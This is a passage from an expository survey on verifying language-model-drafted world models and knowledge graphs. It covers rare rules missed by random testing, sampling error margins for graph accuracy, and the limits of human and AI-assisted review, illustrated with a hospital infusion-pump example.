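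Newer language models still make structural mistakes. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), only 28 of 134 valid game models matched the reference exactly. The language models tested, which included Claude Opus 5, mostly added structure that the reference lacked, whereas drafted ontologies usually leave things out. An addition can be harmless, but it changes the problem the planner solves. If a draft gave the pump a "pause" action that the real device lacks, the planner might rely on it in an emergency.

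### The rule that random play missed

Lehrach and colleagues accept a program once it reproduces their recordings of random play. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, built a case in which programs score perfectly on this kind of test and then lose. The game is a chess variant from the DeepMind paper, played on a five-by-five board and won by capturing the opposing general. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. The tie-break decided 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent planners.

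In each of 20 runs, Aguilar Martín then gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the rules without the tie-break, along with about 40 random games from the real version. The same games served as the acceptance test for the program it wrote. In ten runs, the tie-break had decided at least one of the sampled games, and none of those programs passed. In the other ten it had decided none, and nine programs passed with 100 percent accuracy even though they lacked the rule.

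Planners using different versions of the game then played against a planner with the true rules. The scores count a draw as half a win.

| What the planner used | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The true rules | 2,400 | 49.5% |
| A hand-written program missing only the tie-break | 2,400 | 40.4% |
| The nine GPT-5.4-mini programs that passed | 1,080 | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini programs written from the full rules | 2,400 | 47.1% |

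The hand-written program isolates the effect of the missing rule, a drop of about 9 percentage points. The nine programs that passed did even worse, perhaps because they had other small faults.

A planner without the tie-break treats a game that reaches the limit as a draw, so it has no reason to avoid being a piece down late in the game. Its opponent can win by staying ahead until move 100. Positions where this matters make up less than 1 percent of those the planner visits. The program is therefore more than 98 percent accurate even on the planner's own games, and an average over all positions hides the fault. Random players mostly lose their generals long before the limit, so a test based on their games rarely reaches it.

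Something similar could happen with a morphine pump if nurses always replace syringes early, so that the hospital's records almost never show the pump delivering the last millilitre. A program drafted from those records could be wrong about that last millilitre and still reproduce every entry. A controller that tries to waste as little morphine as possible would run every syringe to the end, which the records barely cover.

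The chance that a test misses a rule is easy to calculate. If the rule matters in a fraction r of independent samples, a test of N samples misses it with probability

(1 − r)^N.

If a rule matters in 1 of 10,000 random transitions, a test of 1,000 transitions will miss it about 90 percent of the time (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). Reducing that to 5 percent would take about 30,000 transitions. Moves within one game are not independent, so Aguilar Martín counts whole games. If a rule matters in a fraction r = 0.0253 of games, a test of 40 games will miss it about 36 percent of the time.

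Multiplying this by the 9-point loss gives an expected loss of about 3 points per draft, but that average includes drafts that the test rejects. Every program that passed the test in this experiment was faulty, so the expected loss from using a draft that has passed is the full 9 points.

### Why more examples did not repair it

Aguilar Martín tried several ways of showing the language model games in which the rule applies, but none of them worked. Each run used 200 games, with fresh games for every round of repair, so the rule was almost certain to appear in them, but all 40 programs from two sizes of GPT-5.4 still lacked it. The experiment was partly at fault, because the error messages had cut off the expected results. After Aguilar Martín corrected this, so that the messages showed a win where the program had returned a draw, 12 out of 12 programs still lacked the rule, although nine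 of them got nearly everything else right.

When the prompt included the tie-break, GPT-5.4-mini wrote it correctly on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate the rules they are given and don't infer missing ones. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet examined the conflicting positions and decided that its draw already matched the specification. This is a reasonable way to read instructions, but it means that a gap in the written rules ends up in the program even when the model can see evidence against it.

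Aguilar Martín acknowledges that the conclusion may not hold for stronger models or for agents with more freedom to experiment. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tests an agent on 25 puzzle games that come without instructions, so the agent has to infer every rule. It keeps a Python model of the game, checks the model against everything it has seen, and simplifies it. Rodionov calls the results preliminary but promising.

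### The test that would have caught it

Testing on positions that a competent planner reaches reveals the missing tie-break. When Aguilar Martín added games played by such a planner, the score of a program that had reached 100 percent dropped to 99.96 percent. That is enough to reject the program, as long as the score isn't rounded up to 100. Playing complete games against a planner that has the true rules exposes the problem more clearly.

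Very few games between competent players may be needed. Aguilar Martín designed another game, Beacon, in which two players must make 16 safe moves in a row between them and then guess a hidden fact about each other. Skilled players always reach the guess, but random players reach it about once in 65,000 games. A program with a deliberate error in the final guess passed all 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 of its games against a correct program. Replacing one random game with a game between competent players produced four mismatches, and the faulty program failed.

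The competently played games have to come from a planner that uses the true rules. If the planner used the draft, a mistake there could steer it away from the positions that would reveal the mistake. A hospital has no perfect copy of its ward to use in place of true rules. The hospital could run the controller on real pumps on a workbench, which would show how a pump behaves with the last millilitre but not how nurses react to the alarm.

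The failure requires a rule that is rare in random play but common in skilled play, and such rules may be unusual in simple games. Aguilar Martín tried five extra rules in Connect Four, and none met this condition because random players also triggered anything that a planner could force. Complete rules also helped. A tic-tac-toe program that passed the random test was correct in all 5,478 reachable positions, apart from a harmless difference in how it handled finished games.

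### Beyond games

Physical systems are harder to describe in code, and the same kind of omission can do more damage there. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) repeated the experiment on simulated control tasks where different physics applies in one small region. Random testing missed the region about as often as the formula predicts. The planner then got stuck at the region's edge in every episode and lost almost all the reward it could have earned. On one task, acting at random did better than the planner in all 100 comparisons. When the region was two-dimensional, none of the 156 drafts whose data included the region recovered the right rule.

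*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) compared code world models on four simulated tasks: crossing between two rooms, reaching with a robot arm, pushing a block and moving a cube. All the models were used with the same planner, which succeeded 97.5 percent of the time with the true physics engine. With the best programs written freely by a language model, it succeeded 45.5 percent of the time on average. These programs did worst on pushing, where no such method succeeded more than 2 percent of the time. Several of them predicted that the block would not move at all.

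Bai's own method averaged 69 percent, but a language model does not write its physics. People supply a few program templates for each task, such as motion with or without contact. The system runs short experiments to choose between them and then fits the constants. This result is good evidence that readable code can support planning once it has the right form, but weaker evidence that a language model can find that form. Pushing still succeeded only 22 percent of the time. Its success rate rose to 96 percent when the true engine rechecked the most promising 30 percent of plans, which is only possible where a true engine exists.

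Some designers use code only for the part of the world they understand well. *CodeWAM* (2026), a system for self-driving cars, computes the car's own motion with a program and leaves the rest of the scene, including pedestrians, to a trained network. People can audit the program, but they can't audit the network in the same way.

Work on world models meant for formal proof is at an earlier stage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that model checking decides whether a formal model satisfies a specification by examining the paths the model allows. If a path violates the specification, the checker returns it as a counterexample. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes putting such a checker inside the drafting loop. A language model would write a PRISM program from a few observations, the checker would look for violations,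 and the language model would revise the program or the task. The resulting models could be used in the guaranteed-safe proposals.

Delgrange reports no experiments. The nearest figure is for industrial control code, which controls a machine, whereas a world model has to predict what the machine will do. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) reports that adding a syntax checker, compiler and model checker raised the success rate of programs written by language models from 47 to 72 percent.

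Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. Its world model predicts that a shortcut is safe, because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange would have the robot track which routes its model has little data on, and have the verifier treat them as uncertified until the robot has collected more. In the chess experiment, the same tracking might have flagged the end of long games, which the random games seldom reached.

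## Checking a draft by machine and by random sample

A program can test a world model by comparing its predictions with recordings. An ontology or a knowledge graph makes no predictions, so auditors have to check its statements. Software can look for statements that conflict with each other or break a stated constraint, but someone has to compare the statements with outside evidence to find out whether they are true. A large graph has too many statements to check them all this way, so auditors check a random sample.

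### Contradictions, broken constraints and failed questions

Suppose a language model drafting the infusion pump ontology adds the rule "every syringe pump serves at least two patients". The ontology already states that syringe pumps are infusion pumps and that an infusion pump serves at most one patient. No syringe pump could satisfy both rules, so if the graph lists Pump 12 as a syringe pump, the reasoner reports a contradiction. Many reasoners can also list the few statements that together cause it. But a reasoner can't determine which rule is false, and an engineer could remove the contradiction by deleting the correct one.

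Suppose instead that the draft states that syringe pumps deliver only opioids. This is false, because hospitals also use them for insulin, but it conflicts with nothing else in the ontology. If someone records that Pump 14 is a syringe pump and delivers insulin, the reasoner infers that insulin is an opioid. It would report a contradiction only if the ontology also ruled that out.

Constraint checkers are stricter because they check the graph as written. If the graph lists two patients for Pump 12, an OWL reasoner may treat them as one person, but a checker for SHACL, the web's standard constraint language, counts two and reports a violation. Engineers can write constraints on types (the object of *delivers* must be a drug), on cardinality (a pump serves at most one patient) and on symmetry (if A is married to B, B is married to A). Constraints can also be wrong. If the opioid rule were a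 constraint, the checker would flag the insulin record even though the record is true.

Checks like these can save people time. *Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective* (2022) describes a project in which students judged candidate facts for Freebase, a former public knowledge graph. Software had already rejected candidates whose subject or object was the wrong type for the relation.

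A triple can also be true and still break an ontology's rules. *GraphMERT* (2025) gives the medical example "β-receptor, part of, human". People have these receptors, but the ontology requires the whole to be a specific structure, such as a cell membrane. *GraphMERT* therefore scores a triple's fit with the ontology separately from its support in a source.

Engineers can also run the competency questions as queries and investigate any that return nothing. This test would catch the false opioid rule only if someone had thought to ask whether a syringe pump can deliver insulin.

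### Consistency checks on 100 million triples

Ghosh and colleagues ran checks of this kind on GPTKB v1.5, the graph extracted from GPT-4.1. Marriage holds in both directions, but only 16 percent of the spouse triples had a matching triple in the other direction. The figure for siblings was 23 percent, the highest among the 20 most frequent symmetric relations.

When the graph records a marriage in only one direction, the reverse triple is missing rather than false, and a program could add it automatically. But if the original triple were false, the graph would contain two false triples that appear to confirm each other. The program would also need a reliable list of symmetric relations. It could not infer one from this graph, because faulty merging sometimes makes relations such as "founder" and "author" appear in both directions. Prompting GPT-4.1 again for missing spouses mostly produced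 wrong names.

Type checks also found more than 4,000 triples about spouses, parents, siblings and children that link a fictional character to a real person. For example, the record for Alexander Hamilton as a character in the musical *Hamilton* names Eliza Hamilton as his wife, but her record describes the real woman. The object of the relation "children" is sometimes a person and sometimes a number. Ghosh and colleagues also found 112,000 subjects with an alias that has its own record, so the graph overcounts its entities by at least 2 percent.

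A graph could pass all of these checks and still be entirely false. For example, every pump record could name the wrong drug and still pass, because each object would still be a drug.

### The error margin of a sample

To estimate how much of a graph is true, auditors draw triples at random, look each one up and calculate the share that is correct. If a share p of n triples is correct, the usual 95 percent error margin is

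1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

About 95 percent of large random samples give a range, the estimate plus or minus the margin, that contains the true share.

For GPTKB v1.5, Hu and colleagues checked 100 triples by hand and found 75 percent correct. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 8.5 percentage points, so the range is roughly 66 to 84 percent. Halving that margin would take four times as many checks. For version 2.0, they checked 200 triples and found 94.5 percent correct, with a margin of 3.2 points and a range of roughly 91 to 98 percent.

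The formula does not include the size of the graph. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, ran simulations on graphs of 26 million to 130 million triples and found that the checking time needed for a given margin of error hardly changed.

The formula fails when nearly every triple in the sample is correct. If 30 out of 30 are correct, it gives a margin of zero, as though the whole graph were certainly true. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, show this happening with a graph that is only 90 percent accurate. They recommend the Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of

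(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 30 out of 30 it gives a range of 89 to 100 percent. For GPTKB 2.0 it gives 90 to 97 percent, slightly lower than the simpler formula.

Much of the time spent checking a triple goes into identifying its subject, so checking several triples about the same subject is quicker. Gao and colleagues timed people checking facts about films and estimated that identifying the subject took 45 seconds and checking the statement took 25. In their test, checking 174 triples drawn individually took 3.5 hours, while checking 178 triples about 24 subjects took 1.4 hours. Both samples gave a margin of error of just under 5 percentage points. Their method picks subjects with probability proportional to their number of triples, then checks a few triples for each, ideally three to five.

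*KGEval* (2016) tries to save more time by using the links between facts, so that one human verdict also settles related facts. Gao and colleagues compared KGEval with their own method on YAGO, a very accurate graph. KGEval needed 204 human checks and 18 hours of computing, while their method needed about 32 checks and less than a second of computing.

### Why the two GPTKB figures are hard to compare

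The rise from 75 to 94.5 percent between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 is too large to be sampling error. It may not be entirely due to the change of model, because the judging changed too. The table shows several verdicts on each graph, and the percentages missing from each row are for triples that the judge considered plausible, implausible or impossible to decide.

| Graph | Judge | Saw a description of the subject | True | False |
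|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.5 | Person, 100 triples | No | 75% | 14% |
| v1.5 | Language model, fixed web search | No | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| 2.0 | Person, 200 triples | Yes | 94.5% | 2.0% |
| 2.0 | Language model, own web searches | Yes | 92.8% | 0.5% |
| 2.0 | Llama 4 Scout, fixed web search | No | 79.9% | 19.9% |
| 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7, own web searches | No | 76.2% | 1.7% |
| 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, own web searches | No | 83.9% | 1.4% |

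The two judges limited to fixed searches labelled almost the same share of each graph false, 19.5 and 19.9 percent. This similarity is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 is hardly better than GPT-4.1, because Llama 4 Scout labelled no triple merely plausible and so probably counted many as false just because its search had found no support. Claude and Gemini, which wrote their own searches, labelled far more triples plausible and far fewer false.

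Descriptions also strongly affect how many triples a judge labels true. Version 2.0 has many entities with the same name, so without a description a judge may look up the wrong entity called Munich. The automatic judge labelled 92.8 percent of triples true with descriptions, and Hu and colleagues report 80 percent without them. The 80 percent figure matches the average of the last three rows. People need descriptions too. In an earlier test, Hu and colleagues checked GPT-5.1's triples by hand without descriptions and marked 83.5 percent true. But GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions, so a wrong description could lead a judge to accept a wrong triple.

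The error margin also leaves out disagreement between people. One of the paper's authors judged all 200 triples from version 2.0, and a second judged 100 of them. They agreed on 90, and the second author marked only 90 percent of the 100 as true. GPT-5.1 is probably more accurate than GPT-4.1, but measuring the difference would require the same people to judge both graphs with the same evidence and labels.

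The automatic judge was harsher than people on v1.5 and more lenient on 2.0, so no fixed correction would turn its figures into human ones. *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2024) found, in an experiment on DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, that language models did about as well as low-quality human annotators and tended to overestimate accuracy. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) still judged language models promising but not reliable enough for real graphs. Current models are stronger than most of those tested, but the table suggests that the evidence given to a judge can matter as much as the model.

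### Where the errors are

Ghosh and colleagues broke down the errors in v1.5 by domain, using a Llama model with fixed searches as the judge. The table starts with the domain that has the most false triples and leaves out triples that the judge labelled merely plausible.

| Domain | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| Sports | 24.1% | 67.5% |
| Science | 23.8% | 70.6% |
| Business | 23.0% | 68.9% |
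| Organizations | 20.0% | 72.2% |
| People | 19.3% | 74.2% |
| Places | 17.5% | 75.7% |

Chance is a simpler explanation for the politics result than the one Ghosh and colleagues suggest, which is that GPT-4.1 mirrors the polarised way people discuss the subject. The percentages exactly match 3 false triples out of 11. If the sample was that small, the Wilson interval for the false rate runs from about 10 to 57 percent. Sports and business have the lowest shares of true triples, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to facts that are numerical or soon out of date. That explanation seems more likely than the one for politics, since a player's current club changes more often than a city's location.

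Accuracy did not fall as the crawl moved further from its starting point, even though fewer of the entities it reached were in Wikidata. An auditor therefore can't assume the errors are mostly in the obscure parts of the graph.

Ghosh and colleagues also sorted 50 triples that they could not verify by hand. In 32 of them (64 percent), the subject was real but the object was wrong, though usually closely related to the right answer. One triple lists William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley represented Ohio's 17th district in Congress and died in 1901. Nine triples had a subject that was obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent. The other nine had a dubious relation, probably because of faulty merging. For example, one gave a television series' identifier in a film database as its "method".

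A type check could catch the identifier, and a date check could catch a current representative who died in 1901. Neither would catch the wrong district, because McKinley was a politician from the right state. Most of the 50 triples had this kind of error, where the object is wrong but closely related to the right one. A hospital's graph might contain "Pump 12, delivers, fentanyl" for a pump that delivers morphine. Both are opioids, but fentanyl is up to 100 times as potent.

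### What a sample leaves behind

In a sample of 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0, four were false, or 2 percent. At that rate, the graph's 38.4 million triples would include about 770,000 false ones. The Wilson interval for four in 200 is 0.8 to 5 percent, so the number could be from 300,000 to 1.9 million. Correcting the four false triples in the sample would leave all the others in the graph.

Checking every triple at one minute each would take about 320 person-years, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. At the speeds Gao and colleagues measured, checking all the triples about each subject together would still take about 140 person-years. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini produced the graph in 70 days.

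An automatic check of the whole graph is more realistic. *FactCheck* (Shami, 2025) describes a system in which several language models check each fact against web documents. Each fact takes about 7 minutes, though many checks can run at once, and each model uses about 1,550 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per fact. Checking all of GPTKB 2.0 would take 60 billion tokens per model, roughly six times as many as building the graph took. This is feasible, but it would not find every error. The judge that labelled 0.5 percent of the triples false would flag about 190,000 in the whole graph. Even if every flag were correct, about three-quarters of the estimated 770,000 false facts would go undetected.

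An auditor also needs a large sample to show that errors are very rare. By the same formula as for a test that misses a rare rule, (1 − r)^N, it takes about 300 correct triples in a row to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are false, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are.

None of these methods finds missing statements, because an auditor can only sample what the graph contains. A graph that leaves out every drug interaction can therefore still score 100 percent for accuracy.

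### Checking some facts more than others

Stratified sampling divides the statements into groups, samples each one separately and combines the results. If W_h is the share of all statements that belong to group h, and p_h is the share found correct in that group's sample, the overall estimate is

p = Σ W_h p_h.

A few checks are enough for a group in which nearly every statement is right or nearly every statement is wrong, but mixed groups need more. The program that sorts the statements into groups doesn't have to be accurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which applies the method to online comments, explains that a person still makes every final judgement. Poor sorting therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

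Sorting facts into groups for sampling is a good use for unreliable automatic judges. *LLMs as Stratification Signal*, by Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, uses language models' verdicts only to form the groups, and people check samples from them. On real knowledge graphs, this reduced the work of checking by 11 to 54 percent compared with other sampling methods.

Separate samples also reveal differences that an average hides. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) checked software that links terms in medical abstracts to entries in standard vocabularies. They estimated that 91.5 percent of the links were correct overall, but 97.9 percent were correct for bacteria and microbiomes and 85.1 percent for chemicals and genes. Experts checked 2,749 links in 13 hours, about 29 percent less time than the same number in random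 order would have taken, because consecutive links often involved the same term. But by the basic formula, a simple random sample of about 120 links would have been enough for the study's 5-point target for the overall margin of error.

GPTKB 2.0 shows a similar difference. Hu and colleagues could not verify the existence of 2 percent of its entities overall and 4.6 percent of those not in Wikidata.

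For safety, the consequences of an error matter as much as its probability. Suppose a hospital's graph has 10,000 facts. Of these, 9,900 are about things like where pumps are stored, and 1 percent of them are false. The other 100 are maximum doses, and 20 percent of those are false. The graph as a whole is still 98.8 percent accurate. A random sample of 200 facts would include two maximum doses on average, and 13 percent of the time it would include none.

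Risk-weighted sampling puts more of the checks where errors would do more harm. The expected harm from a graph's errors can be written as

H = Σ N_h e_h c_h,

where N_h is the number of facts in group h, e_h is the share that is false and c_h is the harm from one false fact. The hospital's graph has 99 false facts about storage and similar matters, and 20 false dose limits. If a wrong dose limit is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrong storage location, the dose limits account for more than 99 percent of the expected harm. The hospital should then check all 100 of them and sample the rest.

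Someone has to choose the harm values, and frequency of use is a poor guide. The DBpedia study by Marchesin and Silvello prioritises facts by their usefulness for later tasks, which makes sense for a search engine. But a hospital may use the dose limit for a rare antidote only once a year, and an error in it could still kill someone. Martinelli and colleagues suggest grouping links by their effect on later uses, though they haven't tested this.

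A proof about a pump controller rests on particular statements, and software can usually list them. Suppose there are 50, and 2 percent of the statements in the whole graph are false. If each of the 50 independently has that same chance of being false, the chance that all are true is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The real chance could be higher or lower, because the 50 are not a random sample of the graph. They may be worse than average, because a planner's search tends to select plans that exploit the model's mistakes. Checking all 50 against pump manuals and drug references, at 20 minutes each, would take about two working days. This check would not catch omissions, such as a dangerous interaction between two of the drugs that is missing from the draft.

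## Having people review the draft

Software can find contradictions and choose samples, but people still have to decide whether a rule is true and whether it matches what the hospital meant. They will sometimes be wrong. If a draft pump ontology contains 20 false rules and a reviewer notices 70 percent of them, the other six go into use. The hospital may trust those six more because someone has approved them.

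One objection in the comments on Dalrymple's 2022 post (published under his online name, davidad) is that people evaluate formal statements badly "even when they're only a few hundred lines long", and that specifications of what people want tend to be large. People would have to approve the specification by informal judgement anyway, the objection goes, so they might as well rely on that judgement directly. Dalrymple answered that informal judgement is inconsistent, even within one person, and that laws have reduced harm by drawing more formal lines.

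He also gave three reasons to hope that people could read the formal text. If there are natural ways of dividing up the world, the best formal descriptions might be surprisingly compact. At least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase, which is highly reliable. AI assistants could help. However, he warned that reading a language model's output cannot replace understanding the formal text, because the output is often untrue.

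### Short specifications are still hard to judge

The evidence on compactness is discouraging. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when. Each person saw starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag and a specification of 17 to 49 symbols. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey it.

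On average they got 45 percent right. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants made most of their mistakes on specifications that allowed a loss, which they judged wrongly more often than correctly. They did better on valid specifications, getting more right than wrong. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The 13 people who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Participants preferred a version that spelled out the symbols in English, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

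Most of these people were new to the notation and all were new to the task, so professional auditors would probably do better. But training may not help quickly. In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), some participants learned actively, with or without feedback. Average accuracy was 65 percent, and neither kind of practice made a significant difference. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), which covers a related logic, documents misunderstandings of basic terms such as "until", even among people with training.

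People do much better with single statements from an ontology. In *LLM-driven Ontology Evaluation*, Tsaneva, Vasic and Sabou report an experiment with 30 statements from a well-known teaching ontology about pizza, half of them with planted defects. Of 2,629 individual judgements, 92.6 percent were correct, and a majority vote was correct every time. The test was easy in some ways, because pizza is a familiar subject and participants chose from a list of possible defects, with an example from a menu beside each statement.

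The two tasks also differ because the pizza reviewers judged one statement at a time, while the capture-the-flag reviewers had to work out everything a set of constraints would allow. Auditing a world model requires both. A nurse can easily confirm that a pump serves at most one patient, but it is harder for her to notice that the pump ontology lets two pumps deliver morphine to the same patient. Every rule in the ontology is short and true, so making it more compact would not help her see the problem.

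### What happens to review when output doubles

Dalrymple's example of Google shows that an organisation can review an enormous amount of formal text. But people wrote most of Google's code, at a speed other people could keep up with. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests (sets of proposed code changes).

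| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

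Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence that the lost review was unnecessary. A developer reverts a change only after someone has noticed a fault, traced it to that change and decided to undo it instead of patching it. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The revert rate may have stayed flat because AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, because people never caught much, or because nobody has found the faults yet.

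For an explicit model, a low revert rate would mean even less. When software is faulty, users often see it fail and complain, but nobody will complain about a wrong maximum dose for a rarely used antidote until a patient needs it. Google's software is probably reliable in good part because people run and test the code as well as read it, and nobody can safely test a specification for preventing catastrophes by waiting to see what happens.

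Having three people review each line, as Google does, helps most when their mistakes are independent. If each is right 92.6 percent of the time, as in the pizza experiment, a majority of three is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each notices only 40 percent of faulty specifications, a majority vote catches 35 percent of them, fewer than one reviewer working alone. Letting a single objection block approval raises that to 78 percent but causes more false alarms. An audit of a safety rule should therefore give every reviewer a veto, though this adds little if all three consult the same AI assistant and believe the same wrong explanation.

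### Advice from a language model

*Large Language Models Assisting Ontology Evaluation* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2025) measured how a language model's advice affects reviewers. In the study, 19 ontology engineers saw 20 ontologies, each paired with a competency question, and judged whether the ontology could answer it. For half of the questions, the engineers also saw a yes-or-no suggestion and a supporting query from o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024.

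| Suggestion | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 83% |
| Wrong | 72% | 44% |
| All questions | 72% | 76% |

The overall gain of four points was not statistically significant. The model was right about three-quarters of the time. If correct advice always raised accuracy by 13 points and wrong advice always lowered it by 28, a model would have to be right about 68 percent of the time before its advice helped on average. A model that was right 95 percent of the time would raise average accuracy by about 11 points, so current models are probably more useful on average than this one.

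The average is a poor guide for an audit, however, because auditors need to catch the model's mistakes. When the suggestion was wrong, the engineers did worse than a coin toss. A language model that advises on its own draft may well repeat the mistakes it made there. Reviewers may not notice any harm, since 63 percent of the engineers strongly agreed that the suggestions were useful.

Code reviewers rely on AI advice in a similar way. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted problems. Those who saw a review from ChatGPT kept 89 percent of the issues it raised. They reported more low-severity problems than developers working alone, but no more high-severity ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study with the same result, in which AI reviews redirected people's attention without saving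 them time.

AI reviewers can still be useful because they notice things that people miss. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT raised only 10 percent of the points that people had raised, but about 40 percent of its additional points were meaningful, though someone still had to separate these from the rest.

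The errors an AI reviewer misses depend on what it has been told. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports tests of AI reviewers on several short programs, each with one planted bug. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mishandled leap year, in every run. When the bug broke a convention of a specialised field and the reviewer had no specification to consult, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the bug and the model. In one program that calculated rates, the AI reviewer objected to something else in all five runs and declared the faulty method correct. A hospital's own rules about pumps are likely to be specialised conventions like these.

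People sometimes make mistakes that the language model does not. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), a model scored 0.97, compared with 0.68 for a human benchmark, on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. The original annotators re-examined 16 disagreements and concluded that the model had found real oversights in their work, but they could see the model's detailed reasoning as they did so. The results of Lippolis and colleagues make it hard to accept their re-examination as an independent check. It would have been better for the annotators to judge the 16 cases again before seeing the reasoning.

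The same order would suit an audit, with reviewers recording their own verdict before they look at the assistant's comments. The assistant's output is also safer when people can check it without trusting the assistant. Lippolis and colleagues suggest running a proposed query against the ontology before showing the query to anyone. Reviewers would have to trust the assistant if it only said that the pump rules were sound, but if it gave an example of two pumps giving one patient morphine, a reasoner could test the example and a nurse could judge it.

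### Translating a rule into plain language and back

A language model can translate a formal rule into English for experts who don't read the notation. To check the translation, a second model that has not seen the original can translate the English back into the notation. A reasoner then tests whether the original rule and the new one imply each other. If they don't, the English version has lost or added meaning.

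Suppose the draft contains the false rule from earlier that syringe pumps deliver only opioids:

SyringePump ⊑ ∀ delivers.Opioid

Formally, a pump that delivers nothing satisfies this rule. In English, "syringe pumps deliver only opioids" suggests that each one delivers some opioid, so the second model might add that requirement. The reasoner would show that the new rule is stronger, and a person could decide which version the hospital wants. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when Tsaneva and colleagues tested its knowledge of ontologies. One question involved two kinds of pet lover, defined by which pets they may have. In every version of the test, GPT-4 missed that a person with no pets could belong to both.

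The round trip can also pass a wrong English translation if both models misread a rule in the same way, because the two errors cancel out and the final rule matches the original. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the rule is true. The opioid rule would come back unchanged from a flawless round trip, but it would still be false because hospitals also use syringe pumps for insulin.

The method works best when the reader wrote the original. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that turns students' proofs into formal statements and then back into ordinary language. In the user study, researchers repeatedly asked the students whether the result represented what they had meant, which the students could judge because they had written the proofs. Someone reviewing a machine-written ontology didn't write it, and can compare the English only with what they know about pumps. The capture-the-flag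 experiment also showed that people can read a specification in English and still misjudge what it allows.

### Showing what the model allows

Reviewers can look at outcomes instead of rules. Besides the modellers that look for surprising events, Dalrymple's 2022 plan includes AI services to search for outcomes that meet the stated requirements but that people would strongly disapprove of. A nurse who has approved every rule in the pump ontology would probably object at once to a picture of Patient A connected to two morphine pumps.

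Some evidence suggests that examples help. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes writing formal definitions of dangerous traffic situations with a tool that displays behaviours a formula allows. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, reported that the tool helped them see where their formulas differed from what they intended, but they did not measure this. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data behind *Little Tricky Logic*, in which people judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in the capture-the-flag test, where people had to consider every possible plan. The comparison is rough because the earlier participants had more training and only two answers to choose from.

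*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further and spares people from reading formulas. A program starts with a large set of candidate formulas and asks the user to accept or reject example behaviours. For a delivery robot, the user might accept picking up an object and then delivering it, but reject doing both at the same moment. Each answer eliminates every formula that disagrees with it. If each answer eliminated half of the candidates, 20 answers would pick one formula out of a million. However, a single mistaken answer could eliminate the correct formula.

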